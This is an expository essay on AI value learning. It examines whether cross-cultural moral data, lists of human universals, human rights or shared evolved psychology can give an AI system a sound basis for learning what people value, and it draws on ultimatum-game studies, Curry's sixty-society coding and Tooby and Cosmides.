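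Data that vary widely on one measure also don't help if the learner needs a different measure. Suppose it describes each society by the lowest offer that people there will accept. It could represent the Quichua, who accepted everything, and the Hadza, who refused 9 of the 21 offers at or below 20%, but not the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, who refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) reviews studies in which people in India and Brazil treated purity and loyalty to the group as moral matters. A system that could represent only harm and individual rights would misrepresent their values, however much data it had.

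Which cultures differ most also depends on the question. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, asked 237 adults to judge seven wrongs, including theft, wife-beating and rape. Participants then judged each act again, supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it happened long ago, or that it happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged acts that happened long ago or far away less harshly, though they still considered them wrong. An authority's approval had this effect in four societies.

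In one study, Storozhnitsa showed the strongest shifts, Yasawa much smaller ones, and urban Californians fell in the middle. In the other, on intentions, Storozhnitsa and Los Angeles were at one end and Yasawa was at the other. A designer looking for the most different societies would therefore choose a different set depending on the study. Even ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 combinations of answers, so a short list of extreme societies is unlikely to cover them.

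These results also suggest a practical problem for value learning. If people judge distant wrongs more gently, a system that learns from their judgments of events on the other side of the world may underestimate how much they care about cruelty at home. Fessler and colleagues also could not rule out that some participants were reporting what people in the distant place would think, and a system could mistake those reports for the participants' own views.

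### A compromise between the extremes

A worst-case rule minimizes the largest distance between the target and any society. On a single scale, that target is halfway between the two most extreme societies, which is 55% in the grain example. This is 35 points from what the first and last societies want, and closer to what the other two want. Any other target would be more than 35 points from one of the extremes. For example, a target of 50% would be 40 points from what the last society wants.

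This method has an advantage when information is scarce, because the designer doesn't need to know how many people live in each society, or even how many societies there are. The guarantee covers any society whose families keep between 20% and 90%. If explorers discover a fifth society whose families keep 73%, the guarantee still holds, whereas an average would change with each discovery.

The disadvantage of the 55% rule falls mostly on the 60 million people in the first society. Under this rule, the average person is 27 points from the share they favour. Using the average per person, 32.5%, would reduce that distance to 15 points but leave the last society 57.5 points from its own rule. Choosing the midpoint gives most people a worse result to protect a small group from a very bad one. That can be reasonable, especially if the small group would otherwise starve.

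But the method measures harm in percentage points, and changes of the same number of points can do very different amounts of harm. If the last society keeps 90% because its harvests fail in eight years out of twenty, giving up 35 points might cause deaths. A society with reliable harvests might barely notice the same change. A designer who cares about the worst case should measure how a change affects people, which requires knowing much more than the two most extreme rules.

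### When an extreme report is wrong

Between 1964 and 1967, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among the Ik, a small population in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda. His 1972 book *The Mountain People* portrayed them as selfish, uncharitable and loveless, and described parents abandoning their children. Turnbull was so appalled that he recommended rounding up the Ik and scattering them across Uganda in groups of about ten, so that their culture would disappear. Margaret Mead praised the book, and the Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on it. Richard Dawkins later used the "utter selfishness" of the Ik to illustrate how much human cultures differ. For decades, anyone listing the world's cultural extremes would probably have included them.

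Turnbull had visited during a severe famine. The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked with the Ik in 1983, found Turnbull's account so far from what he saw that at times he felt he was dealing with a different people. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) reports fieldwork from 2016 to 2018, during which Cathryn Townsend saw households regularly share food, water, beer, clothing and money. The Ik have a saying that it is good to share, and 46 of the 60 people she asked about earth spirits agreed that the spirits cause trouble for people who don't share.

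The researchers also ran dictator games with 120 Ik adults. A dictator game is like an ultimatum game in which the second player cannot refuse. Each participant received 2,000 Ugandan shillings, about a day's wage, and could give any part of it to an anonymous member of the community. Participants gave 30% on average, although the most common choice was to give nothing. That average covers four versions of the game, some of which mentioned a needy recipient or the earth spirits. In the plain version, gifts were about as large as those in other societies. They rose significantly only when the researchers mentioned both need and the spirits.

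A game played in ordinary times cannot show how the Ik would behave in another famine. Townsend and colleagues accept that Turnbull may have accurately described what he saw. He mistook the behaviour of starving people for the settled values of their culture. Someone who knew only his book would have wrongly expected the Ik to keep refusing to share once they had enough to eat.

Suppose a researcher made the same mistake in the last grain society. Families there told her in a bad year that they should keep 90%, but in a normal year they would say 70%. Correcting the report lowers the midpoint from 55% to 45%. The average per person falls only from 32.5% to 31.5%, because that society contains just 5% of the people, and the median stays at 20%. Any error in an extreme report shifts a worst-case compromise by half the size of the error, however few people the report describes.

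Extreme reports are also more likely than ordinary ones to be wrong, even when every researcher is equally careful. When many groups are alike, the ones that look most unusual tend to be those with the largest measurement errors. For example, 15 societies might have exactly the same average offer in the ultimatum game. If individual offers have a standard deviation of 15 points and researchers test 20 pairs in each society, the highest and lowest measured averages will differ by about 12 points by chance alone.

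The 32-point gap that Henrich and colleagues found is unlikely to be due entirely to chance. But the three most extreme averages came from the Quichua, the Machiguenga and Lamalera, with only 15 to 21 pairs each. The five societies with more than 50 pairs all averaged between 33% and 48%. More data would probably have brought the extremes closer together. Small samples are also a problem in Enke's folklore data, which include groups with as few as five recorded motifs. A single tale about justice could make such a group look unusual.

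Even a well-measured society may not have a single value to report. Hadza players in a big camp offered 40% on average, while those in small camps offered 27%. The Hadza would have looked much like students if researchers had visited only the big camp, and would have ranked near the bottom of the table if they had visited only the small ones.

### Cruelty and disagreement

Better fieldwork would not solve every problem with extremes, because some accurate reports describe terrible values. If one society wants to sacrifice all its captives and another wants to sacrifice none, the midpoint is to sacrifice half. A designer could exclude the first society, but would then need a standard for deciding which values are too cruel to count. That standard cannot come from the extremes, since the designer is using it to judge them.

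Who speaks for a society also matters. The captives presumably do not want to die, and recording sacrifice as "the society's value" leaves them out. The grain example keeps the arithmetic simple by assuming that everyone in each society agrees with its rule, but in real societies the people who set the rules are often not the ones who suffer from them.

The coverage test can include cruel societies more safely, because a machine can represent a wish without sharing it. A machine that can represent someone's wish to sacrifice captives is better able to predict it and protect the captives.

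There appears to be no published proposal to train an AI system on cultural extremes alone. Writers more often cite cultural variation as a reason not to treat "human values" as a single target. People's interests conflict at every level, from households to nations, partly because natural selection never gave everyone the same interests. A household robot may have to choose between a parent who wants a quiet evening and a teenager who wants a party. Some people consider a religious food taboo non-negotiable, while others treat food as a matter of taste. On this view, a promise to align a machine with humans in general is incomplete until it specifies what the machine will do when they disagree.

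That is a fair demand, but people may still have enough in common to give a machine some guidance. Almost everyone would welcome a cure for cancer and object to a machine that tortured people. The experiments also found limits to variation. Proposers in all 15 societies commonly gave away more than they had to, and people in all ten societies that Barrett and colleagues studied accepted self-defence as an excuse. Those societies were few, and the researchers were not trying to list everything people share. A broader search would need to start from many more cultures, as Oliver Scott Curry's study of 60 societies does.

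## Learning from lists of human universals

In his 1991 book *Human Universals*, the anthropologist Donald Brown defined universals as features of culture, society, language, behaviour and the mind that have no known exception. His list runs to several hundred entries, including music, jokes, gossip, marriage, hairstyles and wariness of snakes. It also includes moral ideas such as reciprocity, generosity and property. A machine that started from such a list would seem to favour no particular culture.

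Nobody can check a trait in every society that has ever existed. Someone who compiles a list reads ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living among a people, and keeps a trait on the list until somebody finds a society that lacks it. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) points out that Brown's book gives no data for its claims, and treats them as hypotheses that still need evidence.

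A bigger problem for value learning is that Brown listed what people do as well as what they approve of. His list contains rape and rules against rape, as well as male dominance of public life and economic inequality. A designer would have to keep only the entries that people approve of, but some of those, such as favouring one's own group, would still be bad goals for a machine.

### Shared dimensions, different rankings

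Psychologists who compare values across countries often make the more modest claim that people everywhere care about the same few kinds of thing but rank them differently.

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz tested this idea in a 1992 study of students and teachers in 20 countries. Forty groups of about 200 people rated the importance of 56 values on a scale from −1 to 7. Schwartz then drew maps of the values, placing two close together if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. In the best-known version of his theory, ten basic values form a circle. Power is next to achievement and opposite universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. Someone who cares a lot about power therefore tends to care less about universalism.

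A society can fit this circle of values and still rank almost any of them first. In a summary of the 1992 results, Curry and colleagues report that tradition, conformity and benevolence mattered more in communal societies, while self-direction, stimulation and universalism mattered more in contractual ones, where people deal with one another largely through agreements they choose to make.

Jonathan Haidt and colleagues' moral foundations theory proposes five basic moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. On a questionnaire about these concerns, 2,258 people in Asia and 104,893 people in Western countries had almost the same average scores. The largest gap, on loyalty, was 0.08 of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Asian participant would score higher on loyalty than a random Western one about 52% of the time.

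All these people answered an online questionnaire, so they were probably more alike than the populations of their countries are. The theory's best-known finding is that American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness when they make moral judgements, while American conservatives rely more evenly on all five concerns.

A machine could use a shared set of dimensions to decide what to ask about an unfamiliar society, but not to predict the answers. The four grain societies share a dimension, the proportion of the surplus that a family may keep, but the proportion differs in each.

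### Three ways to use a list

In the grain example, the only universal is that the family and the group should both get something, so a list of universals would rule out keeping 0% or 100% of the grain but wouldn't determine which percentage in between to keep.

A designer could use the list to set a learner's starting probabilities. Suppose a learner considers eleven possible rules for a new society, from "keep 0%" to "keep 100%" in steps of ten, and sees one family keep its whole surplus. As in the earlier example, it assumes that families vary around their society's rule with a standard deviation of 15 points. If it started with all eleven rules equally likely, it now gives "keep 100%" a probability of 42%. That probability is below 1% if the designer used the list to start 0% and 100% at one in a thousand each. The learner would then need to see 22 such families in a row before it favoured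 "keep 100%" over "keep 90%".

This keeps the learner from drawing a strange conclusion from one odd family, and enough evidence can still change its conclusions. But the list doesn't help it choose between 20% and 90%, which start out equally likely with or without the list.

Used as a hard constraint, the list would rule out both extremes whatever the learner inferred. This would give some protection if the learning went badly wrong, but only a little, since a machine that left each family 1% would comply. The designer could require at least 10% for each side, which all four societies would accept, but would have to know their four rules to choose that figure, because the universal doesn't specify one. Hard constraints can also conflict. For example, a starving parent who passes a neighbour's full granary cannot both respect property and feed the children.

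The list could also supply a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves the rest unranked. One outcome ranks above another only if every society prefers it. The list alone ranks a rule that gives something to both sides above a rule that gives one side nothing, and it ranks no other pair.

A designer who knew each society's full preferences could rank more pairs of shares. Suppose each society prefers whichever share is closer to its own rule. All four then prefer 20% to 10%, and 90% to 95%, so the designer can rank those pairs too. The designer still can't rank any two shares between 20% and 90%, because the first society prefers the smaller share and the last society prefers the larger.

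Partial orderings are most useful when everyone can gain. Suppose a canal raises a village's surplus from 100 sacks of grain to 120. The village used to give 20 sacks to families and 80 to the store, and now it can give 24 to families and 96 to the store. If people want both to have more grain, every society should prefer the new arrangement. A machine that gave 60 sacks to each would leave the store with 20 fewer than before, and the societies would disagree about whether that was an improvement. The machine might then change nothing until people agreed, but this favours whoever likes the present arrangement.

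The ordering also covers fewer pairs of values as the number of societies grows, because a single dissenting society removes a pair. Seven values form 21 pairs. If societies ranked the values at random, four societies would agree on the order of between two and three pairs on average, and ten societies would usually agree on none. Real rankings are not random, so more agreement should survive, but a designer cannot assume there will be much.

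### Seven behaviours in sixty societies

Curry and colleagues started from a theory, morality-as-cooperation, instead of searching for anything that societies happen to share. The theory holds that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. It uses game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. One player's gain is another's loss in a zero-sum game, while both can gain in a non-zero-sum game, though they may need some rule or habit to do so.

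People who trade favours need a way to deal with those who take and never give back. Rivals for the same field can avoid a fight if the weaker defers to the stronger, if they divide the field, or if they leave it to whoever had it first. Curry and colleagues reasoned from problems like these that people everywhere would consider seven behaviours good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property. Bravery is on the list because a convincing show of strength can settle a contest before anyone gets hurt.

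To test the prediction, they used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. They chose its existing random sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world, including the Maasai, the Hopi, Korea and the Highland Scots. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year.

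The researchers extracted 3,460 paragraphs from works published between 1704 and 2009. The archive's indexers had labelled some of these as about ethics or norms, and the researchers found others with a keyword search. Two of the researchers read them all and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

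On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of codes scored 0.58. Agreement was best for property, at 0.75, and very poor for fairness, at 0.14. The third coder had counted sharing in general as fairness, whereas the authors wanted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. The three coders discussed their differences until they agreed on every paragraph. They ended up with 962 moral judgements, of which 961 were favourable:

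| Behaviour | Favourable | Unfavourable | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Dividing resources fairly | 17 | 0 | 9 |

The only exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief did not fear other people's power. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk recorded approval of respect for property. No society as a whole opposed any of the seven behaviours.

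This is good evidence that approval of helping kin, for example, is extremely common, but weaker evidence that the behaviours are universal in Brown's sense. The average society showed only 4.4 of the seven behaviours, and the evidence on fairness comes from nine societies. If 28% of all societies disapproved of fair division, a random sample of nine would include none of them about 5% of the time. For property, the sample of 54 societies lowers the share that could be missed with the same probability to about 5% of all societies.

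Curry and colleagues argue that the gaps mostly reflect thin records, since ethnographers rarely set out to describe these seven behaviours. Societies with more paragraphs of ethnographic material did tend to show more of the behaviours. But the correlation was 0.43, so the amount of material accounts for only about 18% of the variation, and other explanations remain open.

The method also made approval easy to find. A bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as a favourable judgement. Curry and colleagues' search terms include "loyalty", "friendship", "hero" and "respect", which writers tend to use when a people values these things. They also include "coward" and "cheat", but a passage that condemns cheats counts in favour of reciprocity. An account of a people who cared little about family ties might contain none of these words. This objection applies less to the paragraphs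 that indexers had labelled as ethics, because they did not depend on the search.

### The comments and the authors' reply

In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would count as evidence against the theory. Some utilitarians, who aim to do the most good no matter who benefits, deny that family members deserve special treatment, and some anarchists reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for societies with such views and found none, so these people are probably outliers. This is a fair defence of a claim about societies, but it doesn't help an AI system whose user holds one of these views.

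Bloom also argued that morality covers much more than cooperation. People everywhere care about sex and about what happens to the dead, and their objection to a man having sex with a pig isn't that he cooperates badly. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added two examples: the Indian prohibition on killing cows and the widespread ban on selling kidneys, even though the trade could leave both buyer and seller better off. Bentahila and colleagues similarly object that the theory neglects the disgust behind judgements about purity.

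In their reply, Curry and colleagues suggested that much of sexual morality may be about cooperation. Marriage, for instance, can be an exchange of sexual exclusivity for resources, which would make adultery a kind of cheating. People may protect cows because they see them as family, or as symbols of the group. Disgust becomes moral when it helps solve a social problem, such as keeping people from infecting one another.

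Some of these suggestions may be right, but they are easy to make. Almost any rule that a group shares helps to mark its members, so a theory that can explain a food taboo this way is hard to refute. The authors accept that each explanation needs its own test.

A value learner doesn't need the whole theory to be true. The claim that people everywhere approve of the seven behaviours could be true even if much of morality has nothing to do with cooperation. The comments mostly dispute the idea that cooperation explains all of morality, and they do little to weaken the evidence in the table. But they do show that a system that learned only the seven values would miss things people care about intensely.

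Bloom's simplest example was a punch in the face, which he expects people in any community to condemn. Curry and colleagues answered that harm is wrong only in some contexts, and that punishment and self-defence can be good. The ten-society study of intentions fits both positions, because people need an excuse such as self-defence only for something that would otherwise be wrong.

### Counting words in 256 societies

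Reading thousands of paragraphs is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to count words. They wrote a list of words for each of the seven virtues and another for each matching vice. The family list, for example, includes "clan" and "supermom", and the list for cowardice and meanness includes "miser". The program calculated what percentage of each paragraph's words were on each list. They ran it on 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies, 196 of which were not in the earlier study.

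The program's estimates ranged from 47% of societies for fairness to 90% for group loyalty, with only small differences between regions. But it greatly overestimated how often the values appeared. In the 60 societies that people had coded by hand, the program found fairness in 58%, while the human coders found it in 15%.

Alfano and colleagues report that the program matched the hand coding about 80% of the time. A program that never flagged anything would have matched it 94% of the time, because the human coders had marked only 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs as approving of help for kin. The program flagged 579 paragraphs, only 110 of which the coders had marked.

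The method also cannot distinguish approval from disapproval. It gives "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" the same score. Alfano and colleagues think this is probably not a major problem, since 99.9% of the judgements in the first study were favourable. But a larger sample ought to test whether that figure holds in other societies. The word counts are useful evidence that ethnographers discuss these subjects almost everywhere, but they don't show how many societies dissent.

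The passages that the researchers read themselves are more revealing. The Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. Among the Sarakatsani, herders in Greece, even the victims of an animal thief admired him if he escaped capture. On Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, relatives laughed when boys robbed another village's gardens, and took it as proof of the boys' courage. Pashtun parents in northern Pakistan encouraged their children to steal from other houses and from one another.

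Alfano and colleagues interpret these cases as contests between values, in which admiration for daring outweighs respect for property. This interpretation fits the Sarakatsani well, since they still regarded the theft as wrong. The Bedouin case may not be an exception, because the first study's coding rules required only respect for property within one's own group. The Pashtun children are harder to explain away, since they also stole from each other.

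Other values also had possible exceptions. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Another reported that the Navajo felt no moral obligation to return a gift, although a third had described them as scrupulous about repaying every debt. The researchers found these passages in spot checks, so there may be many more. By Brown's standard, a single real exception removes an entry from the list. It would be more sensible for a value learner to keep the entry and record whose property people think they should respect.

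### What people say makes a person good

An archive contains what ethnographers chose to write down. Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues, in *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, instead asked 643 people at eight field sites to name up to five behaviours that make someone good and up to five that make someone bad. The participants included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, villagers on Tanna in Vanuatu, islanders in Brazil and Fiji, and residents of Kyzyl, a Siberian city. People answered in their own words, so the researchers avoided questionnaire items that make little sense in some places, such as one about love of country.

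They scored each answer by how early a person gave it. The item in position k on a list of n items scores

(n + 1 − k) / n

so on a list of five, the first item scores 1, the second 0.8 and the last 0.2. The researchers added up the scores for each kind of behaviour and divided by the number of participants, including those who had not mentioned it. A high score therefore means that many people thought of the behaviour early.

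Leaving aside vague answers such as "has a good heart", generosity scored highest (0.18), followed by helpfulness (0.17), honesty (0.14), respect (0.13), love (0.11) and kindness (0.10). These scores combine all eight sites, so a behaviour with a high score may not have been prominent at every site. Fewer than three in ten people mentioned generosity, and about as many mentioned helpfulness.

These answers support part of the theory, since generosity, help and respect all make cooperation easier. But honesty, love and kindness have no clear place among the seven behaviours, and bravery and respect for property were not among the leading answers. People may still value those two, since few people asked to describe a good person would begin with "doesn't steal". But the answers suggest that a machine should not treat the seven behaviours as a summary of what people admire.

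The participants also played a game that could reveal whether they broke its rules to favour someone. Those who had mentioned honesty or dishonesty were slightly more likely to play fairly, and participants' religious beliefs predicted fair play better than their lists did. What people call good is evidence of their values, but it predicts only a little of their behaviour.

### How much a shared rule settles

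Even if everyone approves of the seven behaviours, they may disagree about what each one requires. This is a version of Geertz's complaint that what all cultures share is too vague to be informative. In an experiment that Smith and Kurzban describe, one player did three times as much work as another to earn a sum of money. Both believed in fairness, but the player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, and the other thought it fairer to divide it equally.

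Curry and colleagues acknowledge that property rights appeared nearly everywhere but varied in who could own what, including whether people could own "each other". A machine that respected property as slave-owners understood it would return escaped slaves. People also disagree about harm. The *Morality* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes disputes over whether hurt feelings count as harm and whether eating a forbidden food can be wrong when nobody seems to suffer.

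Defenders of universals can reply that even a vague rule excludes some behaviour. A machine that helped strangers steal from children for fun would violate almost anyone's idea of fairness and property. Curry and colleagues also suggest testing hard cases by asking whether the behaviour promotes cooperation. But slave-owners who return one another's slaves are also cooperating, and the philosopher David Wong, another commentator, suspects that the idea of cooperation may be too broad to settle which form of it suits a given situation.

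People can also agree on what two values require but disagree about which should come first. Confucius taught that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow what is right, even against his father. Both valued family and justice. In the 60 societies, the researchers found nine passages in which helping family conflicted with helping the group. They could not measure how societies ranked the two, but they had the impression that family came first in some places and the group in others.

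They predict that these rankings depend on circumstances, with people giving more weight to the kinds of cooperation they need most. This would be a conditional universal, and a machine could use it to estimate a society's priorities from facts about how people live. The study of 60 societies did not test this prediction. Wong doubts that every serious conflict between values has a single correct resolution. If he is right, even a machine that knew all the circumstances could not always work out what to do.

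Neighbouring cultures also copy from each other, and many descend from the same older culture, so sixty societies that share a value may have learned it from far fewer sources. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Curry and colleagues reduced it by using a sample of societies spread across the world, but they accept that some of the problem remains. If the 54 societies that respect property amount to only 18 independent cases, about 15% of societies could disapprove without appearing in the sample, rather than about 5%.

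Even if people everywhere inherited a rule against theft from one ancient source, an AI system that serves them should know about it, because they still have the rule. But a shared source weakens the argument that societies repeatedly developed the rule in response to problems of cooperation, and so weakens the prediction that a newly studied society will have it.

The records may be misleading. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in divine punishment in 15 cultures, warns that databases of coded ethnographies have systematic gaps, unrepresentative selections of cultures and outdated coding schemes. Alfano and colleagues add that the archive is mostly in English, describes people's morals second-hand, and can't be used to compare men with women, or rich with poor, within a society. For example, an ethnographer who spoke mainly to elders could easily conclude that everyone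 in the society approved of respecting elders.

Curry and colleagues reply that incomplete records make their results underestimate how common the values are, since fuller records would probably have included the missing ones. This is a good answer to doubts about how common the values are, but it does not rule out exceptions, because incomplete records could hide those too.

### Human rights and C. S. Lewis's list

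Some proposals for AI depend on something like a list of universals. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022), Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Iason Gabriel argue that researchers often assume a consensus on values that does not exist. They propose using human rights as a foundation because people in many cultures already recognise them. Joel Leibo and colleagues, by contrast, deny that humanity has a shared moral core.

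Human rights are not universals in Brown's sense, since many societies have practised slavery, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids. In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Declaration, the American Anthropological Association objected that one society may consider antisocial what another considers a right. But the Declaration's authority comes from political agreement, not from a survey of customs, so gaps in ethnographers' records matter little. Galton's problem also matters little, because parties can influence one another and still reach an agreement. Who took part matters more, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule when the Declaration was adopted in 1948.

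This foundation also lets a designer reject customs that lists of universals might allow. A machine that followed the Declaration could respect property without returning escaped slaves. It would still face disputes over how to apply the rights and which should take priority. The Declaration includes a right to own property and a right to a standard of living that covers food. Together they would probably forbid a rule that left families hungry, but if everyone has enough to eat, all four shares in the grain example seem compatible with them.

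A 2026 proposal builds on the list that the writer C. S. Lewis added to *The Abolition of Man* in 1943. Lewis collected moral sayings from Egyptian, Babylonian, Chinese, Hindu, Norse, Roman and other sources, and arranged them under headings such as duties to parents, duties to children, justice, honesty and mercy. Curry and colleagues describe a 2005 review that found a similar overlap in ancient texts from eight traditions, including Confucianism, Islam and Athenian philosophy. Six virtues recurred: courage, justice, humanity, temperance, wisdom and transcendence.

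Both lists depend on texts that somebody chose to write down and preserve, so they leave out most of the people who lived in those cultures. Lewis admitted that he was not a professional historian and had used whatever sources were easy to find. He also doubted that civilisations had arisen independently of one another. This did not trouble him, because he did not think widespread agreement could prove a moral law valid. But it is a problem for a designer who treats his list as evidence of what all humans value.

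Lewis's first two headings are a duty to do good to people in general and a special duty to one's own family and country. In the grain example, the first is a reason to fill the common store and the second a reason to keep grain at home. His list does not rank them, so each of the four societies could find its own rule there.

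## Learning from shared evolved psychology

Lists of universals record the values that people state. Evolutionary psychologists look for the mental mechanisms that produce those values, and expect the mechanisms to vary much less than the values do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* entry describes their view of the mind as a set of specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve problems our ancestors faced repeatedly. A machine could use those mechanisms as a baseline for working out why people in different places want different things.

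Tooby and Cosmides (1990) point out in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* that diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen. But no diet will turn her into a dog, because food can affect her only in ways that her evolved development allows. People may likewise have one "innate" psychology that produces different "manifest" psychologies in different environments. A designer can ask whether this innate psychology exists without deciding whether to call it human nature.

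### Why complex mechanisms should be universal

Tooby and Cosmides argue in steps roughly like these:

1. A mechanism that does something difficult, such as seeing, has many parts that depend on one another, and it takes many genes to build them.
2. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes in every child.
3. If people differed in the genes for such a mechanism, hardly anyone would inherit a complete set.
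4. Nearly everyone must therefore have the genes for any complex mechanism that works.
5. The mechanisms behind human values are complex in this way.
6. Nearly everyone therefore has them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, calls the conclusion the "psychological unity of humankind". In his example, a mechanism needs six genes, each carried by one person in ten. If the genes are independent, only one person in a million (0.1⁶) has all six. Even that person would probably not pass the mechanism on. Suppose, for simplicity, that a child takes each gene from one parent or the other with equal probability. If the other parent is an ordinary member of the population, the child has a 55% chance of getting each gene and only a 2.8% chance of getting all six. Natural selection can hardly favour a mechanism that is usually lost within a generation. But if 99% of people have each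 gene, 94% have all six.

People still differ genetically in many ways. Tooby and Cosmides think much of this variety is a defence against parasites, which can go through nearly a million generations during one person's life and adapt to that person's body chemistry. Children are harder for those parasites to infect if their chemistry differs from their parents'. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same layout, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites that eat the wooden house cannot eat the other two, but a person would find every room in the same place in all three. Bodies fit this picture fairly well. Nearly everyone has two lungs and a pancreas, though no two stomachs have exactly the same size and shape. Tooby and Cosmides see no reason to expect minds to differ from bodies in this respect.

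### How much difference the argument allows

The argument works well for something like the eye, but it doesn't quite guarantee that nearly everyone shares a given mechanism. Suppose gene B is useful only to people who also have gene A. If 20% of the population has gene A, and gene B does no harm to the rest, selection for gene B is about a fifth as strong as it would be if everyone had gene A. That slows gene B's spread but doesn't necessarily stop it, so some mechanisms may be only partway to becoming universal.

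Members of a species can also carry the plans for two designs but develop only one. Sex is the obvious example, and some wasps have winged males as well as wingless males with large jaws for fighting. These cases fit the argument, since the whole species shares the plans, but they mean that two people with much the same genes could have rather different motives.

Differences of degree are a bigger problem for value learning. Tooby and Cosmides accept that people inherit them. Nearly everyone may be able to feel pity, for example, but some people feel a great deal of it and some psychopaths seem to feel none. Suppose that every family in the grain example has the same two motives, to provide for itself and to provide for the group. It puts a weight w, between 0 and 1, on providing for itself, and extra grain matters less to either side the more that side already has. One simple formula for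 the family's satisfaction with keeping a share k is

w log k + (1 − w) log(1 − k)

This is highest when k = w, so weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 produce the four societies' rules. The formula also explains the one principle all four share, that both sides should get something, because satisfaction falls without limit as either side's share approaches zero. A machine that understood this mechanism perfectly could predict that principle, but it would still have to find out w. Differences in w between whole societies are more likely to come from upbringing and circumstances than from genes, since Tooby and Cosmides hold that genetic variety makes individuals different but leaves ethnic groups similar.

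The step from complex mechanisms to values is the weakest in the argument. Anatomists can take an eye apart and see what each piece does, but nobody has a comparable list of parts for the sense of fairness. If people learn fairness through general reasoning, the argument does not apply to it. The philosopher David Buller reports that evolutionary psychologists expect the mind to contain "hundreds or thousands" of specialised mechanisms, but most of these have yet to be found. In a later passage that Machery quotes, Buller rejects the idea of a universal human nature as contrary to a truly evolutionary view of our species.

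### Motives shared with other mammals

Sarma and Hay start from mechanisms much older than humanity. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. Their account of the mammalian part comes from Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems:

| System | What it leads a mammal to do |
|---|---|
| Seeking | Explore, and look for food or safety |
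| Rage | Attack a particular threat |
| Fear | Freeze, and later flee |
| Lust | Court and mate |
| Care | Look after its young and others it is attached to |
| Panic and grief | Seek company after a separation |
| Play | Form bonds and practise useful skills |

These seven systems depend mostly on regions beneath the cortex, which differ less between species than the cortex does. Sarma and Hay would give the systems to a learner as starting assumptions and let it work out the rest of what people value by observation. They do not claim that people value only what other mammals value.

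A learner with good starting assumptions needs less evidence, which matters when a machine acts while it is still learning. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family dog is nutritious, fails to notice that the family loves it, and serves it for dinner.

They also hope that many conflicts are shallower than they look. If one friend wants Indian food because she likes spice, and another wants Italian because he likes noodles, a Thai restaurant could please both. Cultures that seem opposed may similarly be pursuing the same motives by different means. That is probably true of some disagreements, but an option that satisfies everyone doesn't always exist, even when people share a motive, as when two parents both need the last sack of grain for their children.

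Sarma and Hay present their idea as an outline. They suggest comparing the goals a machine infers from videos of people with those it infers from videos of other mammals, once the technology allows it. A large overlap would support their approach, but it would not show how strongly a given person feels each motive.

### Values learned from reward

A list of emotions does not explain how anyone comes to care about something as specific as a village granary. Sotala proposes that the brain learns such values from rewards, in much the same way as a reinforcement learning system does. Reinforcement learning distinguishes the reward an agent gets now from the value of its situation, which also includes the rewards likely to follow:

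V(s) = expected total of r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the next reward, and β is the discount factor. A field of young wheat feeds nobody today but has high value to a farmer because it leads to bread.

Evolution influences what the brain finds rewarding. An animal cannot observe its own reproductive success over a lifetime, so it cannot learn to increase it directly. Natural selection instead favours animals whose brains reward the kinds of behaviour that increased reproductive success in the past. Sotala describes a simulation by Satinder Singh and colleagues in which agents could do nothing immediately useful during the first half of their lives. The best reward function made them practise simple skills anyway, because they needed those skills later. Children may enjoy play for its own sake for the same reason.

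Sotala defines human values as concepts that cover situations in which a person has received rewards, and that now feel good or bad in themselves. These feelings depend on the person's state and can spread from one thing to another. Rats usually dislike intense salt, but rats that lack salt begin to want it even before they taste it again. Someone who suffers an assault may come to dread the street where it happened.

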